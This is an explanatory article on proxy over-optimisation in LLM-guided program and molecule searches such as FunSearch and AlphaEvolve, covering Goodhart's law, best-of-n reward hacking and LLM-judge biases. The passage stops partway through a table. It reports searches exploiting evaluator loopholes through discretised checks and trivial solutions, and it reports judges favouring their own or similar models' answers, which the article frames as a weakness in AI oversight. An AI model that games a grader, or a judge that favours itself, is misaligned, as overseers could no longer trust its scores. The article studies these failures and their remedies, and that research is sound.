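# Proxy over-optimisation in LLM-guided search: how an evaluator's favourites narrow what is explored, and which remedies work

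## What is an LLM-guided search, and what does its evaluator do?

An LLM-guided search is an automated procedure in which a large language model (LLM) repeatedly proposes solutions to a problem and an evaluator scores them. The scores influence what the model proposes next. The LLM, a neural network trained on large amounts of text and code, is called the *generator*, and each concrete solution it proposes for scoring is a *candidate*. Researchers and companies use such searches to speed up programs, design molecules, find mathematical constructions and generate research ideas.

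The score is almost always a *proxy*, something measurable that stands in for the quality people want. A search can optimise a proxy so heavily that the score keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls. Researchers call this *over-optimisation*. Because the scores also shape later proposals, an imperfect evaluator can steer the search towards the kinds of candidate it scores too highly, until the generator rarely proposes anything else.

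Two Google DeepMind systems made the design well known. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) introduced FunSearch, which evolves a single short function and drew about a million samples from a fast, fairly small model. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, May 2025) introduced its successor, which rewrites whole files of up to several hundred lines and needs only thousands of samples. The design is now in routine use. According to Google DeepMind's progress report *AlphaEvolve* (2026), the company regularly uses the system to design its next AI chips. *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026) announced its general release in July 2026. There are also several open-source versions, four of which are compared in *What Do Evolutionary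 Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026). They differ in how they select programs and what they show the model, but all of them propose programs, evaluate them and feed the results back.

### One round of the loop

One of FunSearch's test problems was online bin packing, which means packing items of various sizes into as few fixed-size bins as possible, placing each item as it arrives. In practice, people mostly use two simple rules. *First fit* puts the item in the first bin with enough room, and *best fit* puts it in the fullest bin that can still take it. Romera-Paredes and colleagues kept the rest of the program fixed and let the search rewrite one function, which takes the item's size and the free space in every bin and returns a priority for each bin. The item goes in the bin with the highest priority. The search started from best fit.

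A round begins with the choice of *parents*, the earlier candidates that the generator will see as its starting point. FunSearch puts programs with identical scores on every test input into one group, and picks group *i* with probability

P_i = exp(s_i / T) / Σ_j exp(s_j / T)

where s_i is the group's score and T is a "temperature" that sets how strongly the choice favours high scores. A group that leads another by 3T is about twenty times as likely to supply a parent. The temperature falls as programs accumulate and then jumps back to its starting value, so the pressure towards high scorers comes in waves. Within a group, shorter programs have the better chance, a preference that has nothing to do with how well they pack.

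The system builds the prompt from the two chosen parents. It labels the lower-scoring parent version 0 and the higher-scoring one version 1, then adds the header of an empty version 2. The generator writes the body of version 2. The order of the versions is the only information it gets about the parents' scores.

The evaluator now runs the new function on a set of packing problems and combines the results into one number, such as the mean. If the program exceeds its time or memory limit, or produces invalid output, FunSearch discards it. Every other program goes into a database with its score, and the next round draws its parents from there. Such a store of earlier candidates is an *archive*. (FunSearch divides its archive into separate populations to preserve variety.)

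As Novikov and colleagues describe it, AlphaEvolve's round has the same structure, but its prompts contain more information. They usually show the parent alongside other programs for inspiration, with the scores and outputs of each, and the generator typically replies with edits to the parent. Designs also differ in how they handle failures. *CODEEVOLVE* (Assumpção, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) presents an open-source system in which a program that crashes scores zero, but its error log remains available for later prompts.

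These searches normally follow a *best-so-far rule*, which keeps the highest-scoring candidate found to date. A low-scoring proposal therefore uses up one evaluation but does no other harm to the result. The rule stops the best score from falling, but that score is only as reliable as the evaluator. If the leading candidate is ahead because of a scoring error, a better candidate with a lower score cannot replace it.

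### What an evaluator can get wrong

Users of Google's commercial AlphaEvolve service get the language models, the archive and the prompt builder ready-made, but they must write the evaluator themselves, according to Google Cloud's *Logical flow and architecture of the Cloud AlphaEvolve agent*. This can be difficult even for experts. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people work with AlphaEvolve, describes subject experts who started without a complete written statement of what they wanted and spent many months discovering the hidden constraints that would guide the system to valid solutions.

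Evaluators fall into four broad kinds, and each has its own way of going wrong.

The bin-packing evaluator is an *exact program* that runs the candidate and counts the bins correctly. This kind of evaluator errs when what it computes differs from what its author meant. A heuristic may suit the items in the test set but do worse on a different mix of sizes, which is why Romera-Paredes and colleagues finished with a *held-out evaluation*, a test on problems that the search had never used. Sometimes the evaluator has a loophole. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) report a "cheating phenomenon" in their work with AlphaEvolve. One source was a check that replaced a condition on a whole function, such as being positive everywhere, with a discrete approximation. A function can pass such a check and still violate the condition between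 the points checked. They also saw searches drift towards trivial solutions that scored well but were of no interest.

A *simulator* adds a second gap, between its model and the real world. Google's data centres must assign computing jobs to machines, a version of bin packing in which each job needs both processor time and memory. Novikov and colleagues scored candidate scheduling rules in a simulator fed with historical snapshots of the company's workloads. Even a simulator that calculates correctly can mislead, because workloads change and every model leaves something out. The team therefore tested the winning rule on recent workloads that the search had not seen. After deployment, they also compared the simulator's predictions with measurements from the real machines, a direct check that few searches have available.

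A *trained reward model* learns to predict scores from examples that people or experiments have labelled. A chemist might use one to estimate from past laboratory results how strongly a new molecule will bind to a protein, without making the molecule. One variety, the *process reward model*, scores the partial steps of a solution, so that a search can abandon a line of reasoning before it is complete. A trained reward model's errors are statistical, so it may be accurate on average for candidates like its training examples but badly wrong on unusual ones. Average accuracy doesn't make it reliable in a search, because the search selects candidates with high scores, including mistakenly high ones, rather than sampling at random.

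Another kind of evaluator is the *LLM judge*, a language model prompted to score or compare candidates. It needs no labelled examples and can grade qualities that have no formula. AlphaEvolve, for instance, can use separate LLM calls to grade how simple a program is, then either add the grade to the other scores or reject programs that fall short. But a judge may misread the code, respond to how a candidate is presented, or give different answers to the same question. *The Critic Can Hurt* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points to a growing literature on such biases and instability. Georgiev and colleagues list unreliable answers from cheap language models among the weaknesses that their searches exploited.

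Many evaluators used in practice combine these kinds. For example, a program's total score may include its exact running time and a judge's opinion of its readability. The judge's opinion can be wrong, and measuring the running time precisely does not correct that error.

### Selection and advice

An evaluator can influence a search in two ways. Its scores determine which candidates survive and become parents. If it also produces comments, these go into the prompt and directly steer the next proposal. An evaluator whose comments are used this way is a *critic*. In the bin-packing search, selection alone might give the generator a prompt containing two variants of best fit. A critic would add a comment, perhaps that small leftover gaps waste space and the next version should avoid them.

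Some designs keep the two routes separate. HERO, the method in *Overcoming the Weakest-Link Effect in LLM-Driven Program Optimization via Heterogeneous Edit Recombination* (2026), shows the generator the task and the current program but withholds the program's score. The generator suggests a set of small edits, and the scores are used only to find which combinations work. AlphaEvolve mixes the routes, since the scores that decide which programs survive also appear in the prompt. Du and colleagues study searches at the other end of the range, in automated machine learning, where the task is to choose a type of predictive model and its settings. In these searches, an LLM critic turns each new score and the history so far into a short recommendation, such as giving up on one type of model and trying another.

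Proposals are checked more than comments. A bad proposal scores poorly, so the search keeps the best candidate it has already found. Du and colleagues observe that a bad comment usually isn't scored, yet it still influences later proposals. It doesn't replace the best candidate, but it may lead the search to use its remaining evaluations in the wrong place. *BRAPO* (2026) similarly describes ordinary LLM-guided program search as sampling programs from an archive by score while keeping its insights as untested text.

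The evaluator that checks proposals catches the generator's errors but not its own, so selection is not a safe route. A program that the evaluator overrates passes, stays in the archive and becomes a parent.

### Families and narrowing

A *family* is a group of candidate programs built on one idea, even if their code differs in every line. Other terms in the literature are principle, template, scaffold and route. First fit and best fit are two families of packing rule. Several of the heuristics FunSearch found belong to a third, which might be called "tight fit only". They use the fullest bin if the item will fill it almost completely, and otherwise choose a bin that will have more room left over.

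Suppose an item of size 30 arrives and three open bins have 60, 40 and 75 units free, in that order. First fit takes the bin with 60. Best fit takes the one with 40 and leaves a gap of 10, which may be too small for any later item. A tight-fit rule could reject that gap as too large and take the bin with 75, leaving a useful 45. A hundred programs that differ only in how small a gap counts as "tight" are separate candidates that belong to the same family.

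Ran, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *An important Bottleneck in LLM Optimizers*, express the distinction as a mixture. If H is the history of the search so far, the probability that the next candidate is x is

q(x | H) = Σ_f P(f | H) · q(x | f, H)

Here P(f | H) is the probability that the search works within family f, and q(x | f, H) is the probability that it then produces candidate x. *Narrowing*, which many papers call mode collapse, means that P(f | H) concentrates on a few families. q(x | f, H) may stay as spread out as before, so a narrowed search can still produce new code in every round.

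Nobody can observe these probabilities directly, so researchers count the families among the candidates that a search has kept. A plain count misleads when one family has nearly all the members. The *effective number of families* corrects for this:

N_eff = exp(−Σ p ln p)

where p is each family's share of the candidates and ln is the natural logarithm. The sum, with its minus sign, is the entropy of the shares, a standard measure of how evenly they are spread. Ten families of equal size give exactly 10. Now take 50 packing programs, of which 49 are variants of best fit and one uses tight fit. The shares are 0.98 and 0.02, the entropy is about 0.020 + 0.078 = 0.098, and N_eff comes to about 1.1. Two families are present, but for practical purposes the search has one. Had the 50 programs split 30, 15 and 5 among three families, the figure would be about 2.5.

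The number depends on what counts as the same idea and which candidates are counted, and the formula specifies neither. For molecules, Ran and colleagues use a fixed chemical rule that extracts each molecule's core structure. For GPU code, they have a language model label each program's approach using a written list. Finer labels produce more families from the same candidates. The choice of candidates also matters because the best fifty in an archive may be far more alike than everything the generator proposed.

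A low figure also doesn't identify its cause. Suppose the packing search ends at 1.1, with almost nothing but best fit. Its evaluator may have underrated tight-fit programs, for example because there were too few test items for small gaps to add up. But even with a perfect evaluator, the loop could have produced the same outcome by repeatedly drawing parents from its own early successes. Or the generator may produce mostly best fit because that method was common in the textbooks and code libraries it was trained on. A better evaluator would fix only the first of these problems. Anyone who relies on such a search therefore needs to know when the evaluator's scoring determines which families are explored, and what can be done about it.

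## Why can a higher score mean a worse candidate?

Accuracy on average does not protect a search that picks the highest scores. To see why, write each candidate's score as

S = Q + E

where Q is its true quality and E is the evaluator's error. A candidate can reach the top of a long list through high quality, a large error in its favour, or some of both. Choosing the maximum therefore selects favourable error along with quality, even if the errors average zero across all candidates. Economists know the effect from auctions as the winner's curse: the highest bidder tends to be someone who overestimated the item, and so pays too much. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, apply the same reasoning to choosing among a language model's outputs.

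The general principle is *Goodhart's law*, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about British monetary policy in 1975. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) quote its usual wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." How badly the measure fails depends on the kind of error.

### The best of many noisy scores

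The simplest search is *best-of-n sampling*. The generator produces n candidates independently, the evaluator scores them, and the search returns the one with the highest score. It uses no archive or parents, so any damage comes from selection alone.

Suppose Q and E are independent and both follow the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Their variances add, so the scores have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The largest of 100 standard normal draws is 2.51 on average, so the expected top score is 1.41 × 2.51 ≈ 3.5. Since Q and E have the same distribution, each accounts on average for half of any given score. The winner's expected quality is therefore about 1.8, and the rest of its score is luck. The same steps give an expected quality of 1.1 for the best of 10 and 2.3 for the best of 1,000.

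If the two parts differ in size, the share of the score's advantage that is real is

Var(Q) / (Var(Q) + Var(E))

which Gao and colleagues derive for normally distributed quality and noise. With an error variance four times the quality variance, only a fifth of the winner's apparent advantage is real. Under these assumptions true quality still rises whenever the score does. The noise wastes part of the search without turning it round.

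Now suppose the evaluator has a loophole, and 1 percent of the candidates follow a template that always scores 5 but has a true quality of 0, no better than the average proposal. Only about one in 5,000 ordinary candidates scores above 5, so when a template candidate is present, it nearly always has the highest score.

For n = 100, the chance that no template appears is 0.99^100 ≈ 0.37. The winner's expected quality is then 1.77, which contributes 0.37 × 1.77 ≈ 0.65 to the overall average. In the other 63 percent of cases, a template wins unless some ordinary candidate scores above 5. That happens about 2 percent of the time and yields a quality of about 2.7, which adds 0.63 × 0.02 × 2.7 ≈ 0.03. The winner's overall expected quality is therefore about 0.7.

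With 10 candidates, the template is usually absent, and the expected quality is 0.90 × 1.09 ≈ 1.0. With 1,000, the template is almost certainly present and an ordinary candidate beats it about 18 percent of the time, so the expected quality falls to 0.18 × 2.7 ≈ 0.5.

| Candidates sampled | Quality with a perfect evaluator | Random error only: score | Random error only: quality | With the template: score | With the template: quality |
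|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 2.4 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 4.5 | 0.7 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 5.1 | 0.5 |

A single random candidate has an expected quality of 0. With the template present, quality rises to a peak of about 1.1 at roughly 25 candidates and then falls. The score keeps rising throughout, so the decline can't be detected from the scores alone.

Random error wastes part of the search, while systematic error can make it favour worse candidates. Scoring each candidate four times and averaging cuts the variance of independent noise to a quarter, which would raise the real share of the advantage from a half to four-fifths. Averaging doesn't remove systematic error, because rescoring the template gives 5 every time.

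The division is less clean when the noise differs between families. If two families have equal average quality but error variances of 1 and 4, scores above 5 are about sixty times as common in the noisier family, even though errors average zero in both. A candidate from the noisier family with a score of 5 has an expected quality of 1.0, while one from the less noisy family with a score of 3 has an expected quality of 1.5. A search that ranks by score alone would rank the first candidate higher.

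Khalaf and colleagues list four ways true quality can respond as selection gets stronger: it may rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall throughout. They present a proof that it changes direction at most once. In the template example it changes direction twice, so the list is incomplete. With 10,000 candidates, at least one ordinary candidate usually scores above 5, and expected quality recovers to about 2.4. This recovery depends on independent sampling and on the template having a fixed score that ordinary candidates can eventually beat. A real loophole may not have such a score. In an archive-based search, sampling isn't independent, because a template that leads the archive becomes a parent, and its share of the proposals can grow well above 1 percent.

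### What the experiments measured

Measuring over-optimisation requires knowing the true quality of thousands of outputs, and human ratings on that scale are expensive. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI therefore used a reward model in place of human raters. This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters and judged pairs of answers to written instructions. The team trained smaller proxy models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those judgements. They then optimised answers against a proxy and checked the results with the gold model.

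They compared best-of-n with reinforcement learning, which repeatedly adjusts the generator itself so that high-scoring answers become more likely. To put both on one scale, they measured how far the optimised distribution of answers had moved from the original, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For best-of-n it has an exact formula:

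KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

This gives 1.4 for n = 10, 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10.0 for n = 60,000. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed these two curves:

- Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. In the first formula, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and then declines. In the second, the penalty grows more slowly with distance, and the peak comes at d = exp(α/β − 1). Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it held when they tested it at n = 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β and reached higher peaks. A larger generator gained less from the optimisation than a smaller one, but the gap between proxy and gold scores was about the same for both.

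The team proposed that noise lowers α, the slope of the initial gain, and that β comes mostly from the proxy's failures on answers unlike its training data. For example, a proxy may learn from ordinary answers that longer is better, and keep rewarding length after extra words stop helping. This is an interpretation of the fitted curves, since the experiment did not separate the two kinds of error directly. The gold model was itself a stand-in, so the curves also leave out any gap between its scores and what people want.

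The 2022 study varied the amount of training data too, but found no clean law for it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supply one. In a simplified model with normally distributed true rewards, they prove that the gain over the original generator cannot exceed

σ √(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is the standard deviation of true quality, K is the KL divergence the search may use, M is the number of pairwise comparisons behind the proxy, and p is the fraction of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Searching harder can help while K is smaller than the data term. Beyond that point, only more comparisons can raise the ceiling.

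A 500-fold increase in comparisons, from 600 to 300,000, raises the data-limited ceiling by only about 40 percent if every answer is relevant. In practice, K should therefore grow in step with ln(pM). A search that stops short of that misses possible gains, and one that goes much further risks over-optimisation.

Aouad and colleagues tested the law with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, taking the best of up to 8,192 answers. For the smallest proxy, trained on noiseless labels, a curve in √(ln M) explained 99.2 percent of the variation in peak gold score, compared with 99.0 percent for ln M, 80.3 percent for √M and 57.1 percent for a straight line in M. When the labels were noisy, ln M fit slightly better than √(ln M). The evidence for slow, roughly logarithmic growth is therefore much stronger than the evidence for the exact square-root form. The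 ceiling applies to evaluators trained on a fixed set of comparisons, but not to exact programs, which don't learn from comparisons.

The rise and fall still appears in recent work on best-of-n, including *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), but it is not inevitable. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking...*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) put known errors into an evaluator. The generator was a model that turns camera images and instructions into robot movements, and the evaluator was a physics simulator that predicted where each proposed movement would lead. Across 60 simulated tasks and three kinds of error, raising n from 1 to 75 increased the share of tasks completed safely from 43.8 to 47.0 percent. With an error-free simulator, the share reached 49.8 percent. On average, the errors removed about half of the available gain but did not reverse it.

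On some individual tasks, more candidates did lead to worse results. In one, handing over a soda, safe completion fell from 50 percent with 5 candidates to 10 percent with 75. The only error there was random noise in the predicted positions of objects. A likely explanation is that some movements' scores gain far more from a lucky error than others, because a small shift in position can decide whether the simulated gripper seems to hold the can. Khattar and colleagues selected such tasks because they showed the effect, and ran each only ten times per setting, so the individual figures are rough. A test with position noise that covered many more decisions supports this explanation. Although the selection rule accepted only movements predicted to be safe, the number of unsafe choices rose from 95 with 5 candidates to 161 with 75.

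### When the evaluator prunes unfinished work

Best-of-n scores finished candidates. A search that scores partial solutions can save effort by dropping the lowest-scoring ones early, but then no one can see whether those would have succeeded.

*Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) tested such a search on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and MATH, a set of competition problems. At each step, a language model with 7 billion parameters generated eight continuations of every current partial solution. An evaluator scored them all, and the search kept the highest-scoring eighth. The evaluator was either an outcome value model, which estimated the chance that a partial solution would end in the right answer, or a process reward model, which scored whether the steps so far were correct.

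Yu and colleagues compared guided search with repeated sampling, in which the same generator writes complete solutions independently and no evaluator intervenes. Both methods produced the same number of complete solutions, and the study measured *coverage*, the fraction of problems with at least one correct solution. This comparison favoured guided search because it didn't count the many extra steps that guided search wrote and then discarded.

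With a single solution, guided search was well ahead of repeated sampling. On GSM8K, its lead with the process reward model was more than 20 points, but at 16 solutions repeated sampling had overtaken it, and at 32 repeated sampling led by about 5 points. On MATH, search guided by the outcome value model lost its lead at 4 solutions and trailed by about 20 points at 32. The deficit was larger on harder problems, as the results below show for DeepSeekMath, one of the two generators. Each figure is the lead of guided search over repeated sampling on MATH, in percentage points of coverage.

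| Evaluator and number of solutions | Level 1 (easiest) | Level 3 | Level 5 (hardest) | Level 5, absent from training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome value model, 1 | +11.6 | +21.3 | +7.0 | +1.2 |
| Outcome value model, 32 | −3.1 | −15.6 | −23.9 | −32.8 |
| Process reward model, 1 | +8.5 | +12.1 | +2.5 | +5.0 |
| Process reward model, 32 | −11.6 | −42.5 | −37.8 | −39.1 |

To find the cause, Yu and colleagues completed each partial solution many times and checked which ones could still reach the right answer. In 77 to 89 percent of the failures under the outcome value model, there was a step at which the generator had written at least one viable partial solution and the evaluator had discarded all the viable ones. Most of these failures happened when viable partial solutions were rare, which is also when guidance matters most.

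Falling behind repeated sampling is a milder failure than the fall in the template example, because guided search mostly kept improving with more solutions, only more slowly. Coverage also favours repeated sampling, because it assumes that someone can recognise the correct solution among those generated. This holds in theorem proving, where software checks the finished proof, but not where an LLM judge must choose the final answer. The study used small generators that are now old, and it did not test larger evaluators or more training data, either of which might move the crossover. Beyond this study, the best-so-far rule still protects only finished candidates with high scores, not good ideas that the evaluator rejects halfway.

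### Scoring models in scientific search

Drug designers rely heavily on proxies: a predictive model for a molecule's biological activity, a simulated fit to a protein (the *docking score*) for its binding strength, and a formula for how easily chemists could make it. *Evaluating AI-Generated Molecules for Drug Discovery* (2026), a review of these measures, considers their flaws fairly contained when chemists rank existing molecules, but riskier when a generator optimises the scores. In an example from *In Search of Beautiful Molecules* (2025), a generator can raise the docking score by attaching long, flexible carbon chains that touch more of the protein, but the molecule becomes harder to make and less able to pass through cell membranes.

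The best-known experiment on a learned scoring model is in *On Failure Modes of Molecule Generators and Optimizers* (Renz, Van Rompaey and colleagues, 2019). As *Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules* (Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto, 2022) describes it, Renz and colleagues split a set of molecules with known activity into halves and trained three classifiers of the same design. The first was trained on one half and served as the evaluator. The second was trained on the same half with a different random seed, and the third on the other half. Three generators, all older than today's LLMs, then searched for molecules that the evaluator rated highly. The evaluator's scores rose, but the other two classifiers' scores for the same molecules levelled off much lower and sometimes fell. Renz and colleagues concluded that the search had exploited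 quirks specific to the evaluator.

Langevin and colleagues repeated the experiment and disputed that reading. They found that the classifiers already disagreed about held-out molecules from the original data before the search began. For one protein target, the molecules that the first classifier rated highest, at 0.5 to 0.6, scored below 0.2 on the classifier trained on the other half. The scores diverged during the search by no more than this initial disagreement would predict. When they built classifiers that agreed at the start and began the search from molecules like those in the training data, the gap almost disappeared.

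In terms of S = Q + E, the reply shows that ordinary selection is enough to favour candidates with high E, even if the search isn't especially good at finding loopholes. The datasets held only 667 to 842 molecules each, as few as 40 of them active, so the classifiers' highest scores contained a lot of error from the start. The reply acknowledges that it doesn't rule out exploitation. Some molecules that all three classifiers rated well were still useless as drugs, so agreement between classifiers did not guarantee good chemistry. The reply does suggest training a second evaluator on different data before a search begins, as an easy way to check whether the two agree about high-scoring candidates that nobody has optimised.

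In a newer case, *Mitigating Goodhart's law in epitope-conditioned TCR generation using plug-and-play reward designs* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train a protein language model to produce T-cell receptors, the proteins with which immune cells recognise fragments of viruses and tumours. The model was rewarded for receptors that a learned predictor rated as strong binders. Within 40 training steps, the predicted binding score rose sharply and levelled off at a very high value. Meanwhile, the sequences grew less like receptors known to bind the target, and the usual pattern at one end of the natural protein broke down. Deducting reward when a receptor also appeared to bind other targets kept the sequences closer to the known binders. All these measures came from computer models and databases, and the new receptors were not tested in a laboratory. The training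 also changed the generator itself rather than an archive.

Even a formula written by an expert can be such a proxy, because the real goal of a discovery project is often impractical to test directly. In *Scientific discovery as meta-optimization*, Zhang, Sipling and Di Ventra (2026) had LLM agents write solvers for 3-SAT, a classic logic puzzle that asks for true-or-false values satisfying a long list of constraints. They wanted solvers that stay fast on large puzzles, but large tests take a long time, so an expert's objective used results on smaller puzzles to estimate how much computation a solver would need at 2,000 variables. The objective was used to rank an archive of 414 solvers. The solver in second place had never been run on more than 320 variables, and it ranked that high because its results on small puzzles happened to follow a smooth, favourable curve. A solver that had already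 handled 1,810 variables came sixth.

The same objective also produced the best result in the study, the fastest solver measured on puzzles of 2,560 variables. That solver came from one of two runs that kept the objective fixed throughout; the other run never got past 640 variables. A search guided by a simpler objective, the share of puzzles solved at 320 variables, made no progress on larger puzzles, because the score could not rise further once a solver handled that size. A flawed proxy can thus guide a search well and still rank some candidates badly, so the winner needs a test that the search did not optimise. Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention*, a guide for AlphaEvolve users, likewise advises validating winners on held-out data. It also warns that a search may raise one part of a weighted score and neglect the rest, or accept a penalty for breaking a constraint because the gain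 elsewhere is larger. In both cases the evaluator computes the score as written, and the error is in the weights.

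## Which candidates do learned and LLM evaluators favour?

Researchers have measured several systematic biases in LLM judges that could steer a search towards one kind of candidate. Most of the measurements come from single judgements of answers to questions, outside any search, so they indicate the direction in which a judge would bias a search but not the size of the effect.

### Output like the judge's own

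The simplest search with an LLM judge uses the same model to generate and judge candidates. This is risky if the model overrates its own output. But a high score for its own output doesn't prove bias, because the output may be good.

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, got round this problem by holding the answer fixed and changing the judge. Eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Qwen family each answered 620 questions that practising doctors had asked. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without seeing which model had written them. For model j and question q, the bias is

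D_jq = (average rank from the other seven judges) − (rank from judge j)

where rank 1 is best, so a positive value means that the judge placed its own answer higher than the others did. All eight judges showed a positive bias, averaging 1.22 places. It ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. A simple count of wins would have missed this pattern. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above 99.4 percent of their rivals, but the other judges also rated them best, and its bias was 0.97. Qwen 3.5 122B ranked its answers above only 30 percent of their rivals, which was still 0.73 places better than the other judges thought they deserved.

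The bias did not depend on the judges knowing which model wrote which text. Showing the models' names reduced it slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 places on the same questions, and removing the grading criteria left it at 1.26. The judges were probably responding to something in the text, such as its style or the kind of evidence it used.

Doctors had not finished reviewing the answers, so the study measures disagreement among judges, not error against expert opinion. Still, the judges cannot all be right. They ranked their own answers above 65 percent of rival answers on average, but in any single ranking of all eight answers, that average must be 50 percent.

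Not every study finds that judges favour themselves. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, had 20 models answer 100 everyday requests and used two further models to score the answers. They treated two answers as equally good if their scores differed by no more than 0.25 on a ten-point scale. Each of the 20 models then chose between its own answer and an equally good one, seeing the pair in both orders. The bias is

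β = ρ − ρ₀

where ρ is the share of pairs in which the judge picked its own answer both times. The baseline ρ₀ is the share in which it twice picked one particular answer, designated in advance, when neither answer was its own. For LongCat-Flash-Chat, a model from the Chinese company Meituan, β was 0.741 − 0.434 = 0.307. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 it was 0.193 − 0.422 = −0.229, a clear tendency to prefer the other answer. Eight models significantly favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three showed no clear bias.

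These results depend on the two scoring models, which may have biases of their own. Three human experts grouped a deliberately difficult sample of answers by quality, and their groups matched the automatic labels for 79.8 percent of pairs. The baseline also corrects for less than Yang and colleagues suggest. It counts every pair of outside answers in both roles, so it adjusts for judges whose verdicts depend on the order of the answers. It does not remove a general preference for, for example, long answers, which would raise β if the judge's own answers were long. In a search, a preference for the judge's own answers and a preference for long answers would then push the candidates in the same direction.

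Some apparent self-preference is poor judgement. A judge that can't solve a problem may be just as likely to approve another model's wrong solution as its own. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) corrects for this using stand-in models of similar ability. On MATH500, a set of competition problems, the correction removed nearly 99 percent of the measured preference on average. On MMLU, a multi-subject multiple-choice exam, a significant preference remained in 7 of the 11 models.

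Using a different model as the judge is an obvious precaution, but it may not be enough. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, asked nine judges to mark free-text answers from 39 models to exam questions as right or wrong, without an answer key. They used multiple-choice versions of the questions to measure how alike each judge and model were:

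κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Here c_obs is the probability that the two models choose the same option, and c_exp is the agreement expected from two independent models with the same accuracies. A κ of 0 means that the models agree only as often as independent models would, and higher values mean that they make more of the same mistakes.

Judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and marks. Part of this is deserved, because models that resemble a capable judge also tend to be accurate. With accuracy held constant, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge, so similarity accounts for 12 to 42 percent of the remaining variation in marks (the correlation squared). For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71 percent of answers as correct for Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model from the same family,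 and 67 percent for Llama-3.1-70B, even though the smaller Qwen model scored only 41 percent on the multiple-choice questions and the Llama model scored 51 percent. This is probably because a judge accepts mistakes it would have made itself. The models date from 2024, so the size of the effect may be different today.

### Length, polish and familiar wording

Ansari and colleagues also compared answers of different lengths, adjusting for the question, the judge, the model that wrote the answer and its position in the list. Answers twice as long ranked 1.31 places better. In simulated doctor-patient consultations, the difference was 2.7 to 3.0 places once four or more turns were visible. Length itself may not have earned the higher rank, because longer answers may contain more useful information and completeness was one of the grading criteria. Ansari and colleagues describe more direct evidence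 from an experiment by Alvarez-Arenas and colleagues, in which some judges still gave long medical answers high scores when the researchers paired those answers with unrelated questions.

Good writing can also raise scores for other qualities. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) used Llama 3.3 70B to grade texts on 11 aspects of creativity. In preliminary tests, grades for different aspects were so closely correlated that they could not separate fluent but derivative writing from rough but original writing, so the study had the judge assess each aspect separately. Such correlation matters in a search because the first version of a new idea is often rough and may be compared with many polished versions of an old idea in the archive.

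Layout and a confident tone might have similar effects. Ansari and colleagues suggest formatting may be one reason self-preference persists when names are hidden, but they did not vary layout or tone separately, so they have no effect size for either.

An evaluator can acquire a preference for familiar text from its training data. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), people who compare answers to create this data systematically prefer typical text to novel alternatives, which is called *typicality bias*. A reward model trained on their choices can learn to reward typical wording as well as quality, and a language model trained against that reward model produces less varied output.

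LLM judges may add to the human bias. Wataoka and colleagues, as summarised by Ansari and colleagues, found that LLM judges gave higher scores than human raters did to text with low *perplexity*, meaning text that a language model finds less unexpected. This could partly explain self-preference, since a model tends to produce text it finds probable. It can't be the whole explanation, because nine models in Yang and colleagues' study favoured other models' answers.

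### Judges of research proposals

In research, familiar ideas are a bigger concern than familiar wording, and no program can check whether a proposal is worth pursuing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests how well models predict the preferences of experienced AI safety researchers. Ten researchers scored proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals in which a researcher was confident after discussion and scored one proposal at least two points higher than the other on a five-point scale.

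Other researchers agreed with these preferences an estimated 77 percent of the time. The best of 19 models, Claude Fable 5, reached 60 percent, and none of the others was clearly better than guessing. The human standard is uncertain, since the researchers' first, unfiltered judgements agreed only 53 percent of the time. A reader commenting on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that the researchers had too little time and the model too few resources, estimating that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal and noting that the model used few tokens and had no web search.

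To find out what influenced the choices, Baig and colleagues asked five models which proposal in each pair was more important, more tractable and more novel. They then correlated these ratings with the models' overall preferences and with the researchers' preferences. The table gives the range across the five models.

| Quality, as rated by the model | Correlation with the model's preference | Correlation with the researchers' preference |
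|---|---|---|
| Importance | 0.56 to 0.83 | 0.07 to 0.23 |
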